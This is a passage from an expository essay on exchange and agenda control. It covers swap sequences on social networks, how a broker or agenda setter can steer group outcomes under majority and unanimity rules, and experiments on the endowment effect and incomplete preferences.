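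In one example from Gourvès and his coauthors, everyone is linked to a single person in the centre. With 100 people, the centre can swap with the other 99 in an order that gives all 100 their favourite objects. But she can also get her favourite in the first swap if she makes it with the right person. She then refuses to trade again, and the other 98 people keep what they brought. This result is dominated, which can't happen to the pizza committee when every offer is open. Here each swap is a specific offer, and the remaining swaps can't happen once the centre has what she wants. They therefore consider a coordinator who guides the swaps towards a result that is efficient among those the swaps can reach.

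Efficiency alone doesn't prevent favouritism. Li and Zheng (2021), in *Maximum Votes Pareto-Efficient Allocations via Swaps on a Social Network*, describe six people in a line. If the first two swap, they both get their favourites and nobody else can trade. If the second and third people swap first, four more swaps follow and all six gain. Both results are efficient, because the first person gets her favourite in one and only her second choice in the other. A coordinator who cared only about efficiency could therefore leave four people without a trade so that the first person gets her favourite. Li and Zheng propose choosing an efficient result in which as many people as possible gain.

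### How hard is it to find the right order?

A broker who wants a particular result has to find a series of swaps that leads to it. Such a problem is called "easy" here if some method solves every case in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of people. It is called "hard" if it is *NP-hard*. Nobody knows such a method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists think none exists.

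For people who rank the objects without ties, the results so far are:

| Network | Can this person get this object? | Can everyone get the objects on this list? | Find an efficient result | Find an efficient result that helps the most people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row | Easy | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Star (everyone linked to one centre) | Easy | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Tree (branches but no loops) | Hard | Easy | Unknown in 2021 | Hard |
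| Any network | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |

On a tree, the broker can quickly check whether trades can produce a complete list of who gets what, but not whether they can get one object to one person. There is only one route between any two people in a tree, so a complete list fixes the path of every object. With the method of Gourvès and colleagues, the broker finds two neighbours whose objects need to cross, swaps the objects if both people gain, and repeats. If he cares about only one object, he has to work out where all the others should go to let it through, and there may be a huge number of possibilities.

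A row is easier because an object that starts moving in one direction can never turn back. Turning back would return it to someone who had already traded it for something better. Gourvès and colleagues solved the one-object question for people at the ends of a row, but not for people in between. *Good Things Come to Those Who Swap Objects on Paths* (2019) answered several of the questions they left open, and a fast method now exists for the whole row.

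This reasoning about direction no longer holds if people also accept swaps that leave them indifferent. *Object Reachability via Swaps under Strict and Weak Preferences* (2019) shows that the one-object question is then hard even in a row, though it stays easy in a star. This small change to the veto rule can therefore make the broker's problem much harder.

A later model, from *Object Allocation Over a Network of Objects* (Li, Plaxton and Sinha, 2021), links objects instead of people, as if tenants could exchange flats only when the flats were next to each other. Wherever researchers had settled whether a question was easy or hard in the original model, the answer is the same in this one. The paper also gives a fast way to reach an efficient result when several rows meet at one point, which remained an open problem in the original model. *Reachability of Fair Allocations via Sequential Exchanges*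 (2023) studies whether exchanges can reach fair allocations.

Computational hardness gives people little protection from a broker. It concerns the worst cases in large networks, and our three neighbours have only two possible first swaps. In a larger network, a broker who can't find the best order may settle for any order that earns him a commission. He can quickly check whether a series of swaps works by going through it one swap at a time.

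Hardness can even help the broker avoid blame, because a person who ends up with nothing new may be unable to tell whether another order would have got her the object she wanted. An honest coordinator has to solve the same hard problems. She may find it more useful to know the worst that could happen to her. In *Constrained swap dynamics over a social network in distributed resource reallocation*, Saffidine and Wilczynski study a version of this question, which Li and Zheng describe as what level of satisfaction a person can count on whatever swaps take place.

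### Agenda control in voting

Political scientists call someone who decides which proposals a group votes on an *agenda setter*. She has much more power when a majority is enough to accept a proposal. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, give an example with three voters and four policies:

| Voter | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | *z*, *w*, *x*, *y* |
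| 2 | *x*, *y*, *z*, *w* |
| 3 | *y*, *z*, *w*, *x* |

The current policy is *z*, and the agenda setter wants *w*. She first proposes *y*, which voters 2 and 3 prefer to *z*. She then proposes *x*, which voters 1 and 2 prefer to *y*, and finally *w*, which voters 1 and 3 prefer to *x*. Each proposal passes by two votes to one. The group ends up with *w*, although all three voters prefer *z* to *w*.

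If every voter had a veto, voter 1 would block *y* and *x*, and all three would block *w*. The policy would stay at *z*, because a group that decides unanimously can make only changes that benefit every member.

The scheme with three proposals comes from *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976), which explains how a setter can exploit cycles in majority preferences. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result by proving that when policies differ in several dimensions, such as spending on schools and on roads, a series of majority votes can usually lead from almost any policy to almost any other, even one that every voter likes less than some alternative.

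Feld, Grofman and Miller argue in *Limits on Agenda Control* that majority voting pulls strongly towards the centre of the voters' views, so the agenda setter can move a group towards the centre much more easily than away from it.

Looking ahead helps the voters if the setter has to announce all her proposals in advance. Ali and colleagues explain that the best she can then get in this example is *x*. But if she can choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote, three rounds are enough to get her *w*. If the voters reject *y* in the first round, she has two rounds left, which is enough to move them from *z* to *x*. If they accept *y*, she can move them to *w*. Voters 1 and 3 prefer *w* to *x*, so they accept *y*, although both would rather keep *z*. They can't keep *z*, because a majority would vote for *y* over *z* in the final round.

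Ali and colleagues prove that when the group is dividing something like money, the setter can get her favourite result under any rule that requires fewer than all the votes. With *n* voters and *q* votes needed to pass a proposal, this takes at most *n*/(*n* − *q*) rounds, rounded up. For nine voters, that is three rounds if five votes are needed and nine rounds if eight are needed. In each round she can take the share of anyone whose vote she doesn't need. If all nine must agree, she needs every vote, so she can't take anyone's share this way, and the formula is undefined because *n* − *q* is zero.

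The setter also benefits from being able to end the voting. Her power is much weaker if voters can always reconsider, so Ali and colleagues suggest that she may invent an excuse for a deadline.

### Why a bad starting point helps the broker

Unanimity protects people from falling below their starting point, so that point matters a great deal. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) model a setter who makes a single take-it-or-leave-it budget proposal and wants to spend as much as possible, as a school superintendent might. Voters can only accept her budget or fall back on the status quo, so the worse the status quo is for them, the larger the budget she can get them to accept.

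Suppose three voters would ideally spend $9 million, $10 million and $11 million on schools, and each dislikes overspending as much as underspending by the same amount. The largest budget they will accept depends on what happens if they say no:

| Budget if they say no | Largest budget two of them accept | Largest budget all three accept |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $20 million | $18 million |
| $8 million | $12 million | $10 million |
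| $9 million | $11 million | $9 million |

If rejection means no schools, the setter can pass an $18 million budget even when the vote must be unanimous, though all three voters consider it far too high. They would all prefer $11 million, but the setter doesn't offer it. Each voter's veto guarantees that she does at least as well as she would with no schools, but it can't make the setter propose anything better.

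Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing their theory in Oregon, where school districts could raise a limited amount without a vote. The limit depended on what the district had spent in 1916, and in many districts it was zero. If the theory is right, districts with a low limit should end up spending more, other things being equal, because their voters lose more by rejecting a proposed budget. The same reasoning suggests that a rule meant to cut waste by resetting budgets to zero every few years could make some budgets grow.

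Colomer (1999), in *On the Geometry of Unanimity Rule*, finds that when every member of a group has a veto, the closer the starting point is to what the members want, the fewer changes they can agree on. Suppose the houses in a village form a circle, and everyone wants the bus stop as close to home as possible. If the stop is anywhere inside the circle, every move takes it further from somebody's house, so it stays where it is, however inconvenient for the village as a whole.

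Now suppose the stop is outside the village. The centre is one mile from every house, so everyone will agree to move the stop there only if it is now at least one mile from the nearest house, which means at least two miles from the centre. Some sites inside the circle are almost two miles from the house on the far side, so the village will accept every site inside the circle only if the stop is now at least three miles from the centre.

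The ring between one and two miles from the centre has three times the area of the village, which is the smallest ratio Colomer gives for reaching the best overall point. The ring between one and three miles has eight times the village's area, the smallest ratio he gives for reaching every efficient point. He concludes that a group that starts from a very bad point can reach very good results, while a group that starts from a better one often remains stuck with mediocre ones.

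A very bad starting point also gives a broker the most control. If the stop is three miles away, he can propose moving it to outside his own shop, wherever in the village that is, and everyone will accept. After that, each attempt to move it will be vetoed by at least one villager.

### Is steering a harm?

The broker who offers anchovy first leaves the committee with a pizza it prefers to cheese. The committee doesn't prefer pepperoni to anchovy, so by its own preferences it hasn't lost anything. The offers also had to come in some order. If a random shuffle had put anchovy first, John would have the same dinner and no complaint about the shuffle.

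One answer is therefore that steering does no harm unless the broker charges for it or withholds something better. This seems most plausible for a single person. A recruiter might arrange for Nora, who can't rank law against teaching, to get an offer from a law firm first. She ends up in a job she likes as well as any she could have had, and nobody has deceived her.

The opposite answer is that the committee's preferences leave out important losses to individual members. John gets 1 point instead of 3, and David's extra point doesn't compensate him. The committee has no preference only because its members disagree, so one of them may still have lost. If the broker puts anchovy first every week, John always gets the worse deal, whereas a shuffled deck would sometimes favour him.

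Nora can object that the recruiter made a decision that was hers to make, even though she is one person and not a group whose members could complain. She might have wanted to toss a coin, ask a friend or think for another month. Her objection is stronger if the law firm paid him and he didn't tell her. She can make it even if she is happy as a lawyer, because it is about who controlled the choice.

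Steering can leave the committee worse off even by its own standard. Suppose the broker must offer pepperoni, anchovy and the artichoke pizza from the earlier contract example, so the men keep whichever comes first. If every order is equally likely, David averages about 2.37 and John 1.7. A broker who earns a commission on artichokes will always offer artichoke first, which gives David 2.1 and John 1.1. The committee doesn't prefer either of the other pizzas to artichoke, but both men would prefer a random order to this broker. To decide whether he has harmed them, we have to compare his choice with how the offers would have arrived without him, as well as with the other pizzas they could have eaten.

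## Experiments on people and voting groups

A broker who controls only the order of offers can influence what people end up with if they keep what they have whenever they can't rank it against the alternative. In *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*, Knetsch (1989) tested whether people behave this way by giving students a present and then offering to swap it for something else.

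In one class, each student got a coffee mug, filled in a short questionnaire, and then learned that they could exchange the mug for a large Swiss chocolate bar. Students in another class got the chocolate and could exchange it for a mug. A third group started with neither and chose one.

| What students started with | Number of students | Left with a mug | Left with chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 76 | 89% | 11% |
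| Chocolate | 87 | 10% | 90% |
| Neither | 55 | 56% | 44% |

If the gift students received had not affected their choice, about 44% of the mug owners and 56% of the chocolate owners would have swapped. Only about one in ten did in each class. If the classes had similar tastes, 11% of students liked chocolate enough to give up a mug for it, 10% liked the mug enough to give up chocolate, and the other 79% would have kept whichever they were given.

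We can also read this as an order effect if we treat the students as starting with nothing and the present as their first offer. In both groups, most students left with what they got first, whether a mug or chocolate, just as John and David end up with mushroom or anchovy when they start with cheese. The match isn't perfect, because nobody asked the students whether they wanted the present, although few people would turn down a free mug.

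Knetsch then measured in money how strongly people hold on to things. He gave 41 students two small chocolate bars each and asked for the lowest price they would accept for both. He gave 39 others two dollars each and asked how many bars they would want in return. A randomly drawn card set the actual offer, so nobody could gain by exaggerating. Owners valued a bar at $1.83 on average, while students who started with money valued it at $0.90. At a price between these two, a typical student would neither sell a bar nor buy one. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the difference, because Knetsch continued only with groups where at least three quarters of the students passed a practice round.

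### Does the effect last?

Economists call this the *endowment effect*. John List challenged it in 2003 with an experiment on people who trade sports collectibles, and in 2004 with one that used mugs and chocolate bars. He argued that people with a lot of market experience learn to overcome it.

Swapping a mug for chocolate takes no calculation, so it would be odd if people needed years of practice to do it well. Experienced traders may be more willing to swap because their goals differ from those of novices. A dealer who plans to resell whatever he gets cares only about its price, and he can rank any two prices. His willingness to swap therefore tells us little about someone who wants to drink from the mug.

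In *Asymmetries in Exchange Behavior Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Prospect Theory* (2005), Charles Plott, who proposed the path independence condition, and Kathryn Zeiler call Knetsch's result important but reject the usual explanation that people dislike losses. In later laboratory work, the effect disappeared when experimenters changed certain procedures. Knetsch's procedure may have discouraged trading, because his students had to hold up a coloured sheet marked "trade" in front of their classmates.

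If a change in procedure makes people swap freely, they may still have a preference gap, since a gap alone doesn't determine whether they keep what they have. So these results are stronger evidence against the veto rule as a general description of people than against preference gaps.

The effect also appears outside the laboratory, though less strongly. Fehr and Kübler (2022), in *The Endowment Effect in the General Population*, gave people in a household survey either a towel or a notebook at random and let them exchange it at the end of the interview. Only 32% did. If both items were equally likely, half should have swapped, because anyone with a definite preference had an even chance of getting the one they liked less. A rate of 32% therefore suggests that 64% had a preference strong enough to act on and 36% would have kept either item, compared with 79% of Knetsch's students by the same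 calculation.

Fehr and Kübler also found that whether people exchanged their item predicted whether they moved house and was related to whether they took part in the stock market. Some of the people who kept their towel may therefore just be reluctant to change things in general.

### Three reasons to keep a mug

A student might keep her mug because she has a preference gap, because she hates losing things, or because trading is awkward. To compare these explanations, suppose a mug and a chocolate bar are each worth about $5 to her.

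- **Awkwardness:** Holding up the sheet bothers her as much as losing 50 cents. She will swap if someone adds more than 50 cents to the chocolate.
- **Loss aversion:** A loss counts twice as much to her as a gain of the same size. Giving up a $5 mug feels like losing $10, so she wants the chocolate and another $5.
- **A preference gap:** She has two aims. One values the mug at $6 and the chocolate at $4, and the other values them the opposite way round. She wants the chocolate and another $2, which is enough to satisfy both aims.

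All three explanations predict that she will refuse a free swap, a swap that costs her ten cents, and a swap that earns her ten cents. They predict the same if she starts with the chocolate. The small payments that distinguish gaps from ties and circular preferences therefore can't distinguish these explanations from each other. A larger bonus doesn't help much either, because each explanation can fit almost any bonus if we choose the right numbers. We have to change what she owns:

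| Reason for keeping the mug | Ten cents to swap mug for chocolate, or chocolate for mug | Ten cents to swap the mug for an identical one | She owns neither, and one comes with ten cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awkwardness | Refuses | Refuses | Takes the one with the money |
| Loss aversion | Refuses | Accepts | Takes the one with the money |
| Preference gap | Refuses | Accepts | Still can't rank them |

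Having people swap identical mugs tests whether they avoid trading because it is awkward. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) used a similar control, in which people traded tokens they could redeem for a fixed amount of cash. If buyers and sellers disagree about the value of mugs but not about the value of tokens, neither trading costs nor habitual bargaining can explain the disagreement about mugs. Knetsch reports that by 1988 the three of them had ruled out transaction costs as an explanation of such differences. His chocolate prices also suggest that awkwardness isn't the cause, since it could explain them only if filling in a form bothered students about as much as losing a dollar.

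Experiments with tokens can't distinguish loss aversion from a preference gap, because neither would make someone keep a token that is just a claim on cash. Fehr and Kübler measured loss aversion more directly and found no relationship between it and trading. This seriously weakens the case that loss aversion explains their result, unless their measure was poor.

Other experiments tested a theory by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, in which people feel a loss when they get less than they expected. Heffetz and List (2011), in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, treated a mug and a pen identically except for how likely participants were to end up with each. Changing expectations alone reproduced none of Knetsch's effect. *Randomizing Endowments* (2014) describes markets in which people might be forced to exchange their item. The theory predicts that people will be more willing to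 trade as forced exchange becomes more likely, but the results contradicted this prediction.

*Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes* defends the theory by arguing that some people care more about gains than losses, and that earlier tests ignored them. If these people respond to forced exchange in the opposite way from people who care more about losses, the two groups' responses could cancel out in an average. The experiments covered 607 people, and a replication covered another 417. Even if the defence fails, people might still dislike losing what they own, whatever they expected to own.

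### Asking people who own neither

As the last column of the table suggests, experimenters can look for gaps by studying people who own neither option and so have nothing to lose by choosing. But someone who has to choose will pick something, and her choice will look like a preference. Experimenters have therefore given people other ways to respond.

One way to test whether people's preferences are incomplete is to let them postpone a choice. *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* (Danan, 2005) describes an experiment in which people chose between a sure sum and an even chance of two other sums. They could commit at once or postpone the choice to a later session. Committing earned a small bonus, so someone who considered the options equally good would take the bonus and pick either. *Are preferences complete?* (Danan and Ziegelmeyer, 2006) reports that preferences were "significantly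 incomplete".

This method finds only people who expect waiting to help. John and David wouldn't give up a bonus for more time, because they will disagree just as much tomorrow. The method may also count someone as undecided when she simply likes to keep her options open.

In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues had people choose among real goods and charged a small fee for deferring. People who could defer were generally more consistent in the choices they did make than people who had to choose every time. A model with preference gaps, in which people choose an option only if they prefer it to all the others, explained their behaviour better than the standard model of rational choice.

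Another way is to let people have a random device choose for them. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, offered participants a bet on either of two urns, each with a total of 100 red and black balls. Participants won €15 if the ball drawn was the colour they had chosen. They knew the mix in Urn A but not in Urn B. Over 21 choices, the number of winning balls in Urn A fell from 100 to zero in steps of five. Each time, participants could pick an urn or let a fair random device pick for them.

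Someone who is sure that Urn B gives her a 40% chance of winning should use the device at most once, when Urn A has exactly 40 winning balls. But someone who thinks the chance could be anything from 33% to 47%, and prefers an urn only if it is better on every estimate in that range, can't rank the urns when A has 35, 40 or 45 winning balls. She behaves like a committee whose members have the same tastes but different beliefs.

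Cettolin and Riedl excluded people who made clearly bad choices at the extremes, which left 35 of 55. Of these, 48% used the device more than once. When Cettolin and Riedl replaced Urn B with a sure €7.50, only 10% did, so mistakes in choosing between options of nearly equal value don't seem to explain the result. Raising Urn B's prize to €20 led people to use the device at higher values of Urn A, as the model predicts. They also used it more often, 2.6 times instead of 2.1, but this increase wasn't statistically significant.

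The published version, Cettolin and Riedl's *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), is more cautious about what these choices mean. It adds an experiment to check whether people used the device because they couldn't rank the urns or because they liked randomizing. About half of those with the unusual pattern behaved as if they had gaps in their preferences, about a third behaved as if they liked randomizing, and the rest fitted both descriptions. Only about half of all participants had the pattern, so about a quarter of all participants clearly behaved as if they had gaps. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) also finds that people randomize for several reasons, including ties, hedging against uncertainty, and gaps. It concludes that even flexible models without gaps often can't explain people's choices.

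### Letting people say "I don't know"

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked 639 people online to compare gambles that depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. For example, one gamble paid $2 for a verb and $14 for anything else, while another paid $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise. People could rank either gamble higher, rank them the same, or say they didn't know. An algorithm then used their answers to choose a gamble for them, ignoring every "don't know", so they had a reason not to guess.

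In this experiment, 39% of people said "don't know" at least once, but they did so in only about 3% of all comparisons. They seemed to understand how this differed from a tie. When Nielsen and Rigotti asked them to compare a gamble with itself, 93% called it a tie and fewer than 1% said they didn't know.

The 3% figure is far below the 79% of Knetsch's students who would have kept either item. If people have so few gaps, most of those students must have had another reason for keeping their present. But two sums of money are easier to compare than a mug and a chocolate bar. Nielsen and Rigotti found that people said "don't know" more often about gambles that were further apart, and called a tie more often when the gambles were close together. When Nielsen and Rigotti hid some of the payments or wrote them as complicated arithmetic, 76% of a new group of 200 said "don't know" at least once.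 So the rate for simple gambles probably understates how often people have gaps between very different things, although nobody can tell from it by how much.

Some gaps in people's preferences may also go unreported. Nielsen and Rigotti had the same people make the same comparisons without the "tie" and "don't know" options. When forced to choose, people reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had stated, and almost everyone reversed at least one. They may have been careless, or they may have learned what they liked as they went along. But reversals were most common on the questions where other people most often said "don't know", which suggests that some reversals come from unreported gaps.

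Ties can also prevent trades, since a student who likes mugs and chocolate equally will keep either one if trading is even slightly awkward. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) reports an experiment without gambles in which people could select several options from a menu. Models of stable preferences that allow ties or gaps explained the choices of nearly 60% of participants well, and ties were a substantial part of those preferences. An exchange experiment that doesn't test for ties will therefore overestimate how many people have gaps.

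### Do people's aims have to agree?

Nielsen and Rigotti compare two theories of where gaps come from. In Truman Bewley's, a person has one set of tastes but several beliefs about how likely each outcome is. In Robert Aumann's, she has one belief but several sets of tastes. A combined theory says that she ranks gamble *p* at least as high as gamble *q* if and only if

E_π[u(p)] ≥ E_π[u(q)] for every u in U and every π in Π

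Here *U* is her set of utility functions, Π is her set of beliefs, and E_π[u(p)] is the average utility of *p* under belief π. Each pair of a utility function and a belief is a member, and all members must agree.

Most of the gaps seem to come from tastes, such as uncertainty about how much risk to accept, rather than from uncertain beliefs. Among people who were unsure of the odds, 43% reported a gap, compared with 36% of people who were sure. When Nielsen and Rigotti told new participants the exact odds, 37% still reported one.

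The theories also predict that someone who can't rank *p* against *r* won't prefer *r* to a gamble that pays more than *p* whatever happens. Of the strict preferences that test this prediction, 87% agreed with it. For gambles that pay less than *p*, 78% agreed with the corresponding prediction.

This supports the idea that gaps are orderly, but it is weak evidence that several aims have to agree. Ties passed the same tests at almost the same rates, 89% and 79%, since anyone who consistently prefers more money to less will tend to pass them. Dushnik and Miller's theorem also shows that we can always invent a committee that fits a finite set of transitive preferences with gaps. A better test would identify the aims first. An experimenter could ask Nora to rank jobs by pay alone and then by interest alone, and use those rankings to predict which swaps she will refuse.

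### Committees in the laboratory

In *An experimental study of the efficiency of unanimity rule and majority rule*, Dougherty, Pitts and colleagues (2014) had laboratory groups vote on policies that differed in two dimensions. Groups using majority rule reached an efficient policy sooner than groups using unanimity rule and were more likely to have one at the end. Many scholars had expected unanimity to lead to efficient results more reliably, because a unanimous group approves only changes that benefit everyone. In a conference version of the paper, Dougherty, Pitts and colleagues (2009) add that giving members complete information didn't change the main result.

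A veto can slow a group down. Suppose three villagers live at miles 0, 5 and 10 of a 20-mile road, and the bus stop is at mile 14. Each wants the stop as close to home as possible, so every site from mile 0 to mile 10 is efficient. Someone proposes a site at random. The villager at mile 10 accepts only sites between miles 6 and 14, so under unanimity the first proposal has a 20% chance of moving the stop to an efficient site. Under majority rule the chance is 50%, because the other two can outvote her.

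After five random proposals, the stop is at an efficient site 57% of the time under unanimity and 97% of the time under majority rule. Unanimity would eventually catch up with more proposals, but experiments and meetings have limited time. The starting point also matters. If the stop starts at mile 20, the first proposal has a 50% chance of success under either rule, because everyone is glad to move it.

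Dougherty and colleagues also found that groups left efficient policies at the same rate under both rules. This is surprising, because a group that follows the veto rule never leaves an efficient policy. Either the majority groups also rarely left, or some members of the unanimous groups voted for changes that hurt them. The conference version reports that people who made proposals in the final round didn't appear to behave rationally, which gives some reason to doubt that members always acted in their own interest.

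Other experiments study different effects of unanimity. Miller and Vanberg compare how hard it is for groups to agree on a division under majority and unanimity rule in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, and Miller and Vanberg (2014) vary group size. Marina Agranov has run experiments on budget committees, and *When Unanimity Trumps Majority in Budget Committees* describes unanimity's bad reputation in such committees as unfair. Majority rule may therefore work better than unanimity for some tasks and worse for others.

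None of these studies reports giving groups the same proposals in different orders, so the order effect, the central prediction about John and David, remains untested in groups.

An experimenter could test this simply by giving people the villagers' preferences, starting the stop at mile 14, and proposing miles 7 and 9 one at a time, without telling anyone that a second proposal is coming. Under unanimity, the stop should end up at whichever site is proposed first, because the villager at mile 10 will veto a move from 9 to 7 and the other two will veto a move from 7 to 9. Under majority rule, it should end up at mile 7 in either order.

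The experimenter could then repeat the test with villagers who know both proposals, their order and each other's preferences. If they look ahead, as John and David did with the broker's offers, the unanimous groups should end up with whichever site comes last. The majority groups should still choose mile 7.
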